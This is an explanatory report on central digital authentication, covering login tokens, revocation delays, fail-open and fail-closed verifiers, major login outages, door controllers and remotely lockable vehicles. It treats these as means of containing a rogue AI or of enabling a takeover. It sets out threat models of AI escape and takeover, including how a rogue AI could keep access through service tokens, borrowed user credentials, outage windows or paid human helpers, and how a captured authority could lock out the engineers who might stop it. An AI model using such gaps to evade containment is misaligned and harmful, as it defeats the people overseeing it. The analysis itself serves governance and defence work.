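# Central Digital Authentication as a Means of Containing or Empowering AI

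## Authentication, central authorities and the power to refuse

Authentication is the process of establishing who or what is making a request. A guard does this by recognising a face, and a website does it by checking a password. In central digital authentication, one remote service, called an authentication authority, does it for many doors, accounts and machines. The authority issues credentials and can withdraw them. A credential is anything that proves an identity or a permission, such as a password, key, badge or certificate. The door, shop terminal, server or chip that checks a credential before acting is called a verifier. Verifiers act only for holders of credentials that the authority has issued and not withdrawn, so the people who run the authority can refuse anyone.

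Withdrawing a rogue AI's credentials might help people contain it. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of those responsible for it, and containment means stopping it from acting or spreading, whether or not anyone destroys it. But an AI or a small group that captured the authority could refuse everyone else, and so advance a takeover, which means gaining control over a society in a way that others cannot reverse.

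Little has been written on this exact question. Most relevant work comes from computer security, from compute governance (the study of how to steer AI through the chips and data centres it runs on) and from research on the concentration of power. Computer security is the most reliable source on how logins work, but it mostly considers thieves, careless staff and departing employees. An AI that works to keep its access is a different kind of opponent, so how far those findings apply to it is partly a matter of judgement.

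An employee at a company of 10,000 people might sign in once in the morning and use that login to enter the office, view her payroll account at an outside firm, and reach the cloud servers she looks after. Engineers call this single sign-on.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

The employee's login is meant to show who is asking. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under its definition, a claimant proves possession and control of something that belongs to an account, such as a password or a hardware key. This does not prove that a human is at the keyboard. Software that holds the employee's password, or takes over her open session, can pass as her.

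Authorisation is the separate decision about what the employee may do. Even if her login is genuine, the payroll system will not show her a colleague's salary. In NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, 2020 guidance for networks that trust no user or machine by default, a component called the policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. A companion component then opens or closes the connection. The guidance covers "non-person entities" as well as people, so an AI agent with its own account goes through the same checks as the employee.

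### One request, there and back

Suppose an employee opens the payroll site. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) divides such a login into seven steps. In the first two, which happen before she visits the site, her company creates an account that links her details to her means of logging in, and loads that account into its login service. When she opens the site, the payroll server sends a request to the company's authentication authority. She proves her identity to the authority, with a hardware key for instance, and the authority sends the payroll server a statement that she has done so. The server checks the statement and opens a session, without the payroll firm ever seeing her password.

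A digital signature makes the statement believable. It covers the name of the issuer, the intended recipient, the time of issue, the period of validity and the time the employee last logged in. The authority produces the signature with its signing key, a secret it uses to make credentials that verifiers accept. The payroll server holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Anyone who obtains the signing key can therefore write a statement about any of the 10,000 employees that will always pass the payroll server's check.

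### Asking every time, or accepting a token until it expires

Users would not tolerate logging in again for every click. NIST's *Session Management* warns that people who are constantly prompted find workarounds, which defeat the purpose of the login. So after login the authority usually issues a token, a short-lived credential that verifiers accept until it expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard for systems that let applications act on a user's behalf, describes two token designs. In one, the token is only a reference number, and the cloud server must look it up with the authority each time the employee presents it. In the other, the token is self-contained, so the server can check its signature and expiry time without further contact with the authority.

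The choice between a reference number and a self-contained token matters most for revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. A revoked reference number stops working at the next lookup, but a server will keep accepting a revoked self-contained token until it expires unless someone builds a separate channel to notify the server. If a token lasts an hour and the authority withdraws access at a random moment in that hour, the holder keeps access for thirty minutes on average and sixty at most. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for building and releasing software, may take up to an hour to respond after an administrator deletes a user's account.

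Constant lookups also reduce privacy. In *Ten Axioms for Digital Identity Design*, Taylor, who runs the company LedgerDomain, objects to any credential whose verifier must contact the issuer at the moment of use, because each contact leaves a record of what the holder was doing. After intruders breached the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011, investigators used logs of such checks to identify roughly 300,000 affected users, almost all in Iran. But this contact is useful for containment, because an authority that verifiers consult on every request can cut off a rogue AI at its next request.

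Microsoft has tried to get the benefit of both designs. Tokens from Entra, its login service, last one hour by default, and Microsoft found that shortening them made the service less reliable without removing the risk. Its alternative, continuous access evaluation, lets tokens last up to 28 hours and sends verifiers a signal when something important happens, such as an administrator disabling the account. The signal can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Microsoft says the longer lifetime doesn't affect security, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that extended lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". The caution is justified. Working signals cut the longest time a disabled account could keep access from an hour to 15 minutes, but that time rises to 28 hours if something blocks the signals and nothing else intervenes.

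Revocation at the authority may also fail to reach every verifier. NIST points out that in a login across organisations, the authority and the outside service keep separate sessions, and ending the first does not necessarily end the second. The company could close the employee's account while her payroll session stayed open. Under NIST's guidelines, authorities "should" notify outside services when they close an account, but they are not required to. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that would make a server withdraw all of one user's tokens, but it was still a draft in early 2026.

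Removing some of a user's access takes longer than removing all of it. In Microsoft's system, removing the employee from the group with access to the cloud servers can take up to a day to have effect, so an administrator in a hurry has to revoke all her sessions. Mistakes also take time to undo, since email typically comes back 35 to 40 minutes after someone re-enables a disabled user.

### When the authority does not answer

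A verifier is fail-open if it permits an action when it cannot reach the authority, and fail-closed if it refuses. Security engineers tend to favour refusal. In its *fail secure* entry, NIST describes a shutdown that "prevents loss of secure state", but says the failure may still do damage. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes "failing open", which MITRE attributes to a wish to save on administration and support.

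Real systems mix the two. During an Entra outage, Microsoft's backup service renews tokens for people who are already logged in and rejects new logins. Renewals make up more than 90% of Entra's authentications, so most staff would notice little. The backup cannot look up current group membership or risk scores, and by default it relies on data from the start of the session. It extends sessions even where company policy requires a new login every hour. It still enforces revocations, so a user whose token the authority has revoked stays locked out.

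An administrator can turn off the default for a given policy, and the backup then refuses access whenever it cannot check a condition. Microsoft warns that this blocks people the policy doesn't apply to. For example, if a strict policy applies only to senior administrators and the backup cannot check who holds that role, it has to block everyone.

Under the permissive setting, an outage prolongs the access of a rogue AI with an open session, unless someone has already revoked it. The strict setting would stop the AI, but it would also stop the staff trying to deal with it, and anyone able to disable the authority could lock the company out of its systems.

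### What makes a control point a chokepoint

The power to refuse matters little if the person refused can go elsewhere. The word "chokepoint" originally described narrow sea passages such as the Strait of Hormuz, and the Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* traces how the term spread to production, infrastructure and data. A Goldman Sachs discussion of economic warfare applies it to areas where one country is dominant and "there are few, if any, substitutes". For access control, a chokepoint is a control point that most actions of a given kind must pass through, that few people control, and that nobody can replace quickly.

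The authentication authority at the employee's company qualifies as a chokepoint. The door, the payroll firm and the cloud servers all accept authentication only from it, and a handful of administrators run it. Replacing it would mean registering a new authority with every verifier, one at a time, and some of the people who would do that work need the old authority to log in. SecurityWeek, reporting on NIST's zero-trust guidance, drew attention to the same concentration, noting that a subverted policy engine would do damage whether the cause was an attacker with valid credentials or a legitimate user's mistake. The company's authority could be used to shut down only that firm, however, and the larger claim about controlling a society requires authorities that whole populations depend on.

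A news site might let readers sign in through any of four large technology companies or with a password of its own. Few people may control each of the four login services, but none of the services is a chokepoint for reading the news, because a reader refused by one can use another. Temoshok and colleagues note in general terms that a service may accept several credential issuers. However, a site normally ties each account to the login that created it, so a reader with ten years of saved articles keeps them after a refusal only if she linked a second login beforehand. A login service can therefore be a chokepoint for her account even though it isn't one for the site as a whole. A rogue AI could also use the other logins, so refusal by one service would do little to contain it.

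### Four states of a key

All of this assumes that the right people hold the authority's keys. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) sorts the possibilities by whether a key's owner can use it and whether an adversary can, which gives four states. Schneier (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, called the idea brilliant and extended it to accounts "or anything similar". It also applies to an authority's signing key, where the consequences are greater.

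| State | Who can use the key | If it is the employee's password | If it is the authority's signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Owner only | Normal work | Only the authority can issue credentials, and everyone depends on how its staff behave |
| Loss | Nobody | The help desk resets it | No new tokens; people drop out as their old ones expire |
| Leak | Owner and adversary | An intruder works alongside her under her name | An adversary can create credentials for anyone while service looks normal |
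| Theft | Adversary only | An intruder has her access and she has none, until a reset | The adversary decides who gets in, and the authority's own staff may be outside |

Eyal counts everything except "safe" as failure. He notes that a bank customer can replace a compromised key by proving her identity some other way, whereas a cryptocurrency owner has no one to appeal to. The employee is like the bank customer, because the authority can issue her a new password, but the authority itself is more like the cryptocurrency owner. If the authority's signing key is stolen, administrators at the door company, the payroll firm and the cloud provider must each install a replacement, which Temoshok and colleagues allow them to enter by hand. They can do this only if they have an independent path, a way to exercise control that still works when the main system fails or is captured.

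Centralisation also makes people lose access at the same time. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost in a year and 10,000 employees each depend on a separate key, about 100 of them lose access in a typical year, and colleagues cover for them. If all 10,000 depend on one signing key, the average is still 100 a year, but in most years nobody loses access, and about once a century everybody does. Eyal's calculations assume that keys fail independently of one another, and people who share an authority lack the protection that independence gives.

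Adding a second key does not automatically help. Eyal gives an illustration in which a key has a 2% chance of being lost, 2% of being leaked and 1% of being stolen, so a single key is safe 95% of the time. If there are two such keys and either is sufficient, the system works only if no adversary has a key and the owner has at least one, which has a probability of (0.95 + 0.02)² − 0.02², or 94.05%. Requiring both keys gives the same figure. Either way, the second key raises the risk of failure from 5% to 5.95%. Threshold control, in which any *k* of *n* key holders must act together, starts to help with three keys. Eyal found that requiring any two of the three is best in many realistic settings.

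Mike Smith, a reader of Schneier's post, asked what state an account is in if its rightful user is also the adversary. This problem matters more for central authentication than for cryptocurrency. Eyal's scheme classifies keys from the owner's point of view, so a signing key held only by the people entitled to it is "safe", even if they intend to use it to lock out their opponents.

### Refusing an AI is also refusing people

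Suppose the employee sets an AI agent to work on the cloud servers under her own login. Taylor describes agents that already read email, write code and execute transactions with their users' permission, from inside the defences meant to keep intruders out. If her agent goes rogue, the company can disable her account, and the agent will probably lose access to the servers within minutes. Disabling the account also locks her out of the servers, her payroll account and the office.

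Giving the agent its own credential is an obvious improvement because the company can then revoke the agent's access without revoking its user's. This helps only as long as the agent has not acquired other credentials, including the user's. It also leaves the power to refuse access unchanged. The events that trigger revocation in Microsoft's system include a deleted or disabled account, a changed password, an administrator's order and a high risk score. None of them depends on whether the account belongs to a program or a person, or on whether the administrator's reason was good.

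Most of the design choices therefore involve a trade-off. Short-lived tokens, fail-closed verifiers and a lack of other ways in would make it easier to contain a rogue AI, but would also make a captured authority more dangerous to everyone else. The opposite choices would protect people from the authority but leave a rogue AI more room to act. A few measures may favour people over software. For example, a metal key to the office door would let an employee in after a hostile authority had locked her out. An AI without a body could not turn the key, though it could pay or persuade someone to do so.

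## Login services and what stops when they fail

Companies adopt single sign-on because it saves work. Suppose the employee's company uses 300 outside services. If each service kept its own passwords, 10,000 employees would need up to three million passwords, and someone would have to close 300 accounts whenever a person left. With single sign-on, an administrator registers each service once with the company's authentication authority, which in this role is called an identity provider. Each registration takes little work but adds another service that nobody can log in to when the authority fails.

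Website certificates concentrate trust in a similar way. Before the employee's browser sends anything to the payroll site, it checks that the server belongs to the payroll firm. The server sends a certificate, which ties the site's name to its public key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The browser accepts the certificate if that authority is on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists. Any authority on them can normally issue a certificate for any site, which is why the breach at DigiNotar could expose users as far away as Iran.

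A site that one certificate authority refuses can apply to another, but it has no alternative if browser makers stop trusting its certificates. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted authorities. Its customers, including the Dutch government, had to find replacements, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. The lists are therefore a tighter chokepoint than any single authority. A certificate authority that breaks down does less harm at first, because the certificates it has issued keep working until they expire. Industry rules are shortening that period. New certificates have been capped at 200 days since March 2026, and the cap will fall to 47 days in 2029.

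### Four outages

Nobody switches off a large login service to find out what depends on it, so the best evidence comes from accidents.

On 14 December 2020, Google's User ID Service, which checks the credentials of everyone with a Google account, began rejecting users' requests. According to the company's final report, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), engineers had begun moving the service to a new system for allotting storage in October, but parts of the old system stayed in place and recorded the service's usage as zero. When a grace period ended, automatic controls cut the service's storage allowance to match. The account database could no longer save changes, so its data became outdated. For security reasons, the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so it rejected everyone's requests.

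The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to Bergen and Grant's *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (2020). Gmail, Calendar, Meet, Docs and Drive stopped working, and Fortune (2020) quoted a user who had to turn on the bedside lights by hand. TechPowerUp reported that web search, which needs no login, kept working. About 85% of requests to Google's cloud storage also succeeded, but GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was hit harder because nearly all of its requests needed authentication. According to the timeline in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), Google's engineers found the cause after 25 minutes. They switched off the storage limits in one data centre, then everywhere five minutes later. They had evidently kept access to those controls, although many internal tools also failed, according to IsDown's *Google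 Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020), a copy of Google's preliminary statement.

Microsoft's outage of March 2021 began when an automated system removed a signing key that was still needed. The system retires old keys on a schedule. Staff had marked this one "retain" for a migration, but a bug made the system ignore the mark. Microsoft's *Preliminary RCA* (2021), an early analysis of the causes, dates the removal to 19:00 UTC on 15 March. Applications check login tokens against a public list of Microsoft's keys. As each application fetched the updated list, it stopped accepting tokens signed with the removed key. Teams, Exchange, SharePoint and the portal for administering Microsoft's cloud failed, along with other companies' products that relied on the same login.

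Monitoring alerted the engineers, who restored the list at 21:05, about two hours after the removal. But applications store their own copies of the list and refresh them at different times. An application would have kept working until it copied the faulty list, and some kept failing after the repair because they had not yet refreshed. The last affected storage systems recovered at 09:25 the next morning, after Microsoft forced a refresh. Customers of the data company Snowflake could not connect through Microsoft's login for about fifteen and a half hours, according to the times in Snowflake's *Multiple AZURE Regions* (2021).

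Microsoft says its backup service runs on separate systems and network paths, but the service did not help in March 2021. It could issue tokens, but applications still checked them against the damaged list. An independent backup for logins has to cover checking credentials as well as issuing them.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began in the network its logins depend on. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected all of the company's data centres, and a bug in the tool that audits such commands meant it failed to block this one. Facebook (2021) explained that the servers that translate its web names into network addresses were still running but had lost contact with the data centres. They are designed to stop advertising their location when that happens, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

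The outage lasted more than five hours, according to a New York Times article republished by San Jose Inside. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp stopped working, and people who used a Facebook account to sign in elsewhere could not log in to shopping sites, televisions or thermostats. Some employees' badges no longer opened buildings and conference rooms. Techyes' *Facebook outage instagram whatsapp* (2021) reports that employees who had logged in to Google Docs before the outage kept their access, while colleagues who needed a fresh login through their work accounts had none. This is consistent with how tokens work. Organisations unconnected to Facebook also noticed slower networks, because billions of devices kept trying to look up its missing addresses. Krebs on Security (2021) cites one internet organisation that saw a 40% rise in such traffic.

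Facebook's engineers had lost both their normal remote access and the separate emergency network, so the company sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the machines are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers then had to restore services gradually, which they had rehearsed, because a sudden return of tens of megawatts of demand could have damaged electrical systems. Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident.

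The failure at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025 concerned permissions more than identity. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of the booking-software company Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. Outside requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, which applies policies and usage limits. In May, engineers had added code that could not handle blank entries in a policy. On 12 June a new policy contained some, the database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished distributing an off switch within forty. One of the larger regions took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's interim statement, preserved in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud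 Major Outage* (2025), puts the whole incident at three hours.

BTW Media reports that streams and rented infrastructure that were already running largely survived, but customers had trouble getting new machines or changing settings. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found that services could not authenticate to the parts of Google Cloud they relied on. The outage also disrupted other companies' authentication services, including Persona, which verifies identities for other businesses (*Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues*, 2025), and ID.me, a login service (IsDown, 2025).

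Google promised afterwards to make Service Control fail open. This is sensible for a usage limit, since the worst result is that someone uses too much. The same rule applied to a permission check would let a rogue AI with a disabled account back in during an outage. Google's summary does not separate the two cases.

### Dependency loops

A dependency loop exists when the people who must repair a service need that service to make the repair. Facebook's engineers needed the network to reach the machines that ran it, so they had to travel to the data centre. If the data centre's doors had also depended on the failed systems, with no guard or key as a backup, the trip might not have helped.

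Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, was caught in such a loop on 18 November 2025, when its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. It uses its own products to control its employees' access, and its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Customers log in to a dashboard to control how Cloudflare handles their sites, and the login page uses a Cloudflare test called Turnstile to tell people from bots. Turnstile was also down, so customers without an open session or a credential for automated access could not log in to make urgent changes.

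By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and it describes a drill on 7 April with more than 200 participants. Previously only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. Wider emergency access shortens an accident, but it also gives an intruder more people to impersonate, a problem common to all emergency accounts.

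Circular dependencies can also involve a supplier's help desk. In December 2020 GitLab could not file a support ticket with Google because filing one required a Google login, and its staff noted that they needed a channel that did not run on Google. In June 2025 Google's console was down, and they again could not open a case the usual way. GitLab's *Incident Review* shows that they reached Google through Slack and email instead. Google took about an hour to post its first notice of the 2025 outage because its status page ran on infrastructure that had failed.

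An emergency control can also be part of a dependency loop. Cloudflare's software for connecting employees' devices has an emergency override that disconnects all of them. During an earlier Cloudflare outage, on 12 June 2025, the override was unavailable because it relied on the same storage service as the products it was supposed to bypass. Anyone counting on an emergency control to contain an AI would need to trace the control's dependencies in advance.

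### Measuring dependence

Market share is the easiest measure of how much a society depends on one login service. Economists square each company's share and add the results, which gives the chance that two randomly chosen users depend on the same company. For four login services with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. But if the two largest keep their account data with the same cloud provider, 70% of users depend on that provider, and the sum becomes 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54, even though each login service's share is unchanged. Market share also doesn't show whether users have a substitute, and a service with a small share could still be the only way into a hospital's records.

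Counting the services that fail together captures some of what market share misses. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) lists more than twenty Cloudflare products or groups of products that failed during an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes. The cause was the loss of an outside cloud provider that supported one storage service, Workers KV. Cloudflare did not name the provider, but its own outage began seven minutes after Google's. Such a count treats all services as equal, however, and is usually available only after a failure.

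The most useful measure for judging a chokepoint is the smallest number of components whose loss stops a given function. Cloudflare's dashboard provides a real case small enough to work by hand. In June 2025 customers had three ways to log in:

- A password, which requires Turnstile.
- A Google account, which requires Google's login service.
- Their own company's single sign-on, which requires Access, Cloudflare's login product.

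According to Hartman and Desai's account, all three also required Workers KV. The table shows the effect of losing one component at a time and omits any other connections between the components.

| Component lost | Password | Google account | Company single sign-on | Can anyone log in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnstile | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's login service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
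| Workers KV | No | No | No | No |

Login is possible when K and (T or G or A) is true, where each letter means that the component with that initial is working. If K fails, everyone is locked out, although someone who saw only the three buttons on the login page would guess that three things had to break first.

Workers KV has dependencies of its own. It once stored its data with two outside providers, but earlier in 2025 Cloudflare cut them to one because keeping two in sync had caused inconsistent data and extra work. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) says the company knew it was accepting more risk. If each provider were down 0.1% of the time, failed independently of the other and could carry the load alone, storage would be unavailable for about 32 seconds a year with two providers and almost nine hours with one. After the change,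 a single provider's failure is enough to stop logins, and users can't tell this from the login page.

The answer also depends on how one defines the function. On 12 June, losing Workers KV stopped people logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard, but customers' software could still change the same settings through Cloudflare's programming interface. A study of whether an authority could paralyse a hospital or a government would have to list every way of performing each essential action, including those that only software normally uses.

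### National identity schemes

Governments can attach more functions to one authority than any employer can. India has gone furthest with Aadhaar, which covers more than a billion people. The Unique Identification Authority of India runs a central service that compares a fingerprint, face or one-time code with its records, and welfare offices, banks and phone companies use the result to decide whether to serve someone. The system is still operating in late 2026 and has a record of wrongful refusals.

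The European Union is building a looser system. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app for documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records, which state registers will confirm. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to introduce it. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By December a Latvian official was predicting that practically no country would meet it, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported the new expected date. There will be no single European authority, as the title of Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) indicates. Whoever captured one country's system could refuse that country's residents but would have no direct power over the other 26. The wallet is also optional, so its importance as a chokepoint will depend on how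 many services stop accepting the physical documents it copies.

In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, announced a national digital ID, partly to stop illegal working. It was to cost £1.8 billion over three years, and SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports that nearly three million people signed a petition against it. His successor, Andy Burnham, dropped the scheme in July 2026. Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work, as New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) notes. A state can therefore demand proof of identity without making every check depend on a new central credential.

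### Accidents and deliberate refusal

Outages are good evidence of how much could stop if a login service refused requests. A verifier that gets no valid answer behaves much the same whether the cause is a software bug or a deliberate order. A storage setting at Google can disable bedside lamps, and a network command can keep Facebook's staff out of their meeting rooms, so a person or an AI in control of the same systems could do at least as much.

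These outages are worse evidence of how long a deliberate refusal would last. When Google's login failed, its own staff were affected too, and everyone wanted it fixed. Someone using an authority to seize power could leave most accounts alone and refuse only opponents, journalists or the engineers able to intervene. Most users would notice nothing and have no reason to press for a repair. The people in charge of each failed system also helped to restore it. Microsoft's engineers could put the key list back, and the people sent to fix Facebook's data centres eventually got in. A hostile authority would revoke those engineers' credentials first. The hours in the incident reports are best read as repair times under full cooperation, and a refusal that someone was working to maintain could last much longer.

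None of the four outages lasted long enough to test how people adapt. Several Facebook employees compared theirs to a "snow day". A company locked out for a month would have time to look for ways around the failed authority.

The accidents also suggest that switching off a login service is a poor way to contain a rogue AI. In June 2025 Cloudflare's Access product refused every login that depended on a person's identity. It still accepted service tokens, which are credentials for software, and machine certificates, and it still applied rules based on network addresses. An AI agent with a service token could have kept working while its supervisors were unable to log in. Microsoft's missing key had a more thorough effect, because verifiers rejected tokens that had already been issued. It would have stopped an AI relying on those tokens, but only as each application refreshed its list of keys,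 and it also stopped a great many people.

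## Doors, vehicles and machines

The employee's badge works on the same principle as her login to the payroll site, but people won't wait at a door for a distant server to respond. Engineers therefore keep a copy of the authority's decisions close to the lock. That copy determines how soon a revocation takes effect and how long the door keeps working when the network fails.

### From card to lock

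A card reader beside the door powers the chip in a person's card and reads its data. A phone can be used instead of the card. According to *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide, the reader sends the data to a controller, which looks the person up in a list of cardholders and their permissions, decides whether to let them in and signals the lock. A central server enrols staff, changes permissions and logs events.

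In a design that the trade publication CampusIDNews calls extremely common, the controller accepts any card on its own list and checks the server only for cards that aren't on it. If an administrator revokes a card on the server, the controller keeps accepting it until its own list is updated too.

A controller can also follow a timetable. The Security Industry Association (2024) gives the example of entrances that unlock when the business day starts and lock when it ends. In a system sold by Keenfinity, a controller that loses contact with the server still admits people using its own database, but it loses site-wide functions, such as preventing someone from using one card to enter twice without leaving.

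A door that is offline also receives no updates about who may enter. Verkada's *Offline Operation*, a manual for doors managed over the internet, gives the example of an outage that begins at eight in the morning. Bob joins the company at nine and gets a badge. At ten his badge doesn't work, but Alice, who has worked there for two years, can still open the door with hers. The connection returns at eleven, and Bob's badge works within seconds. By the same logic, someone dismissed at nine could still have opened the door at ten.

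Verkada's controllers keep their last instructions even after a power cut, and the manual mentions no expiry date. While a controller is offline, its list of who may enter becomes outdated. If the employee's company replaces 15% of its 10,000 staff each year, about four people leave and four join every day. After a month offline, roughly 120 new employees could not get in and 120 former ones could, but the door would still work correctly for almost everyone.

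Other systems cut off access sooner. Most doors at Michigan Tech use a downloaded list, but some store only the last few cards, according to the university's *Card Services Offline Swipe Access*. UBC Okanagan's *Keys and Salto* tells staff at the Canadian campus to renew their cards daily at a reader by the entrance, because access lasts 24 hours. Salto, which makes those locks, also has a system that lets a door that has lost its connection extend a key for three days at a time, up to 30 days in all. For US federal buildings, NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* recommends refreshing stored card records at least every 24 hours, because a revoked card stays "valid" until the next refresh.

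All this helps when the server breaks down, but much less when someone hostile is running it, because connected controllers will accept a new list that leaves out the technicians. Locking them out takes longer if the locks are offline, because the authority would have to stop renewing their cards and wait for them to expire, which takes up to a day at UBC Okanagan. CampusIDNews' *Princeton takes contactless access control all the way to the interior door* (2012) describes 3,700 dormitory locks of this type, with renewal periods from 48 hours to a semester. Princeton connected them by Wi-Fi anyway, partly so that it could lock everything down at once.

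### Why a lockout works better from the outside

Lock makers call a lock fail-safe if it unlocks when the power fails and fail-secure if it stays locked. These terms differ from fail-open and fail-closed, which describe what happens when a verifier cannot reach its authority. A fail-secure lock with a working battery might therefore belong to a fail-open system.

Fail-secure locks are much more common where the lock controls only entry, according to iDigHardware (2022), a website about door hardware and building codes. A fail-safe lock on an outside door would let anyone in during a power cut. On most doors, the inside handle works with either type of lock. Locks that could stop people leaving, such as electromagnetic locks, generally have to release when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. In the 2024 International Building Code, the triggers for unlocking stairwell doors are a fire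 alarm, a loss of power, or a signal from emergency staff, according to iDigHardware (2012, since updated).

These rules exist because of fire. *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, requires that employees be able to open exit doors from inside "without keys, tools, or special knowledge". Exit doors must also have no device that could block an escape if it failed. Prisons and mental institutions may lock people in, but only if supervisors are constantly on duty and there is a plan for getting everyone out. Hillenbrand (1981), an OSHA official, told the manufacturer Johns-Manville that it could not make staff press an electronic release before the push bar would work, because people in a smoke-filled room might not find the release. British rules require bus doors to open from both inside and outside, according to the vehicle standards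 agency (DVSA, 2026).

So a central lockout can stop people entering more easily than it can stop them leaving. If the employee is in the server room when a hostile authority withdraws her badge, she can still reach the machines. She can also go home, but she may not get back in. A data centre with a night shift would be harder to take from its staff than one that runs unattended.

The law guarantees only a way out of the building, so it doesn't help a technician in the lobby who needs to get further in. An owner who ignores the law could also fit locks that trap people.

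### The doors of a data centre

NIST's guidelines treat a server room as an inner perimeter inside an outer one, such as the lobby. The outer area may require only a card, while the most sensitive areas require a card, a PIN and a biometric such as a fingerprint. Each layer gives the authority another chance to refuse entry, and a technician refused at the outer door can't reach the server room.

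The number of buildings that share an authority matters more for a takeover. *Physical Access Control Systems 101* describes standalone systems, which control one site and typically have no connection to the agency's wider network, and enterprise systems, which control most or all of an agency's sites. Standalone systems tend to be more common, but agencies find them a nuisance because each site enrols its own visitors and is slow to remove people who leave. An enterprise system lets an administrator end someone's access to every site from one place, so anyone who captured it could lock out every technician. With standalone systems, an intruder would have to capture the sites one by one, but a rogue AI's human helpers would also keep their badges for longer.

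### Tractors, buses and a building

More and more vehicles and industrial machines have connections that let someone else change or stop them. The strength of the evidence varies considerably among the three best-known cases.

The tractor lockout is the most famous of these cases and the least certain. *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report reprinted by CTV News, says that Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, in spring 2022. Some of the machines travelled 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves reportedly found that someone had locked them remotely. DW notes that CNN relied on an unnamed source, and the coverage offers no independent confirmation of the lockout.

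It is also unclear who ordered the lockout. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealer, while The Drive points out that the reports do not identify anyone. The answer matters because a dealer can presumably reach only the machines it looks after, whereas Deere is the world's largest maker of farm machinery. Even on CNN's account, the lockout stopped the thieves from using the machines but not from hauling them away.

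In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo, examined two electric buses in a disused mine, where outside signals could not interfere. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reproduces its findings. A three-year-old Dutch bus from VDL could not receive software over the air, but a new Chinese bus from Yutong could. Yutong also had access over the mobile network to the system that manages the bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not test this.

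Readers of the press coverage could easily miss Ruter's qualification, "in theory", because Fortune (2025) quoted it only after saying that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* makes clear that Ruter reported no actual shutdown. Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. That is hard to reconcile with the access to battery and power systems that Ruter found.

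Later reviews have not settled the matter. Britain's transport secretary told Parliament that Yutong's roughly 600 buses in England get their updates in a workshop, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). That may not be true of Norwegian buses. A review by the consultancy EY for the Danish operator Movia documented no reason to single out Chinese buses, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no vehicles. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia will tighten its security anyway.

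The German office building is the only one of the three where investigators examined the locked devices. In 2021 an engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers it had installed there. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), intruders had wiped three-quarters of the building's devices and locked them with a password meant to protect them from tampering. The manufacturers could not undo this. For several weeks staff had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers.

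Nobody knows who did it or why, since the intruders left no ransom note and the devices kept no logs. The security company Limes Security eventually recovered the password, which the intruders had used on every device. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different one. An intruder can set this password if nobody else has, and an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA passes on the trade association's advice that installers should always set it themselves and give it to the building's owner.

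### Denying machines to a rogue AI

A rogue AI running on a server doesn't need to go through doors, so locking them does little to contain it. Locks would matter if it had robots or people working for it who needed to enter a building. For the robots and vehicles themselves, the useful power is the ability to stop them remotely.
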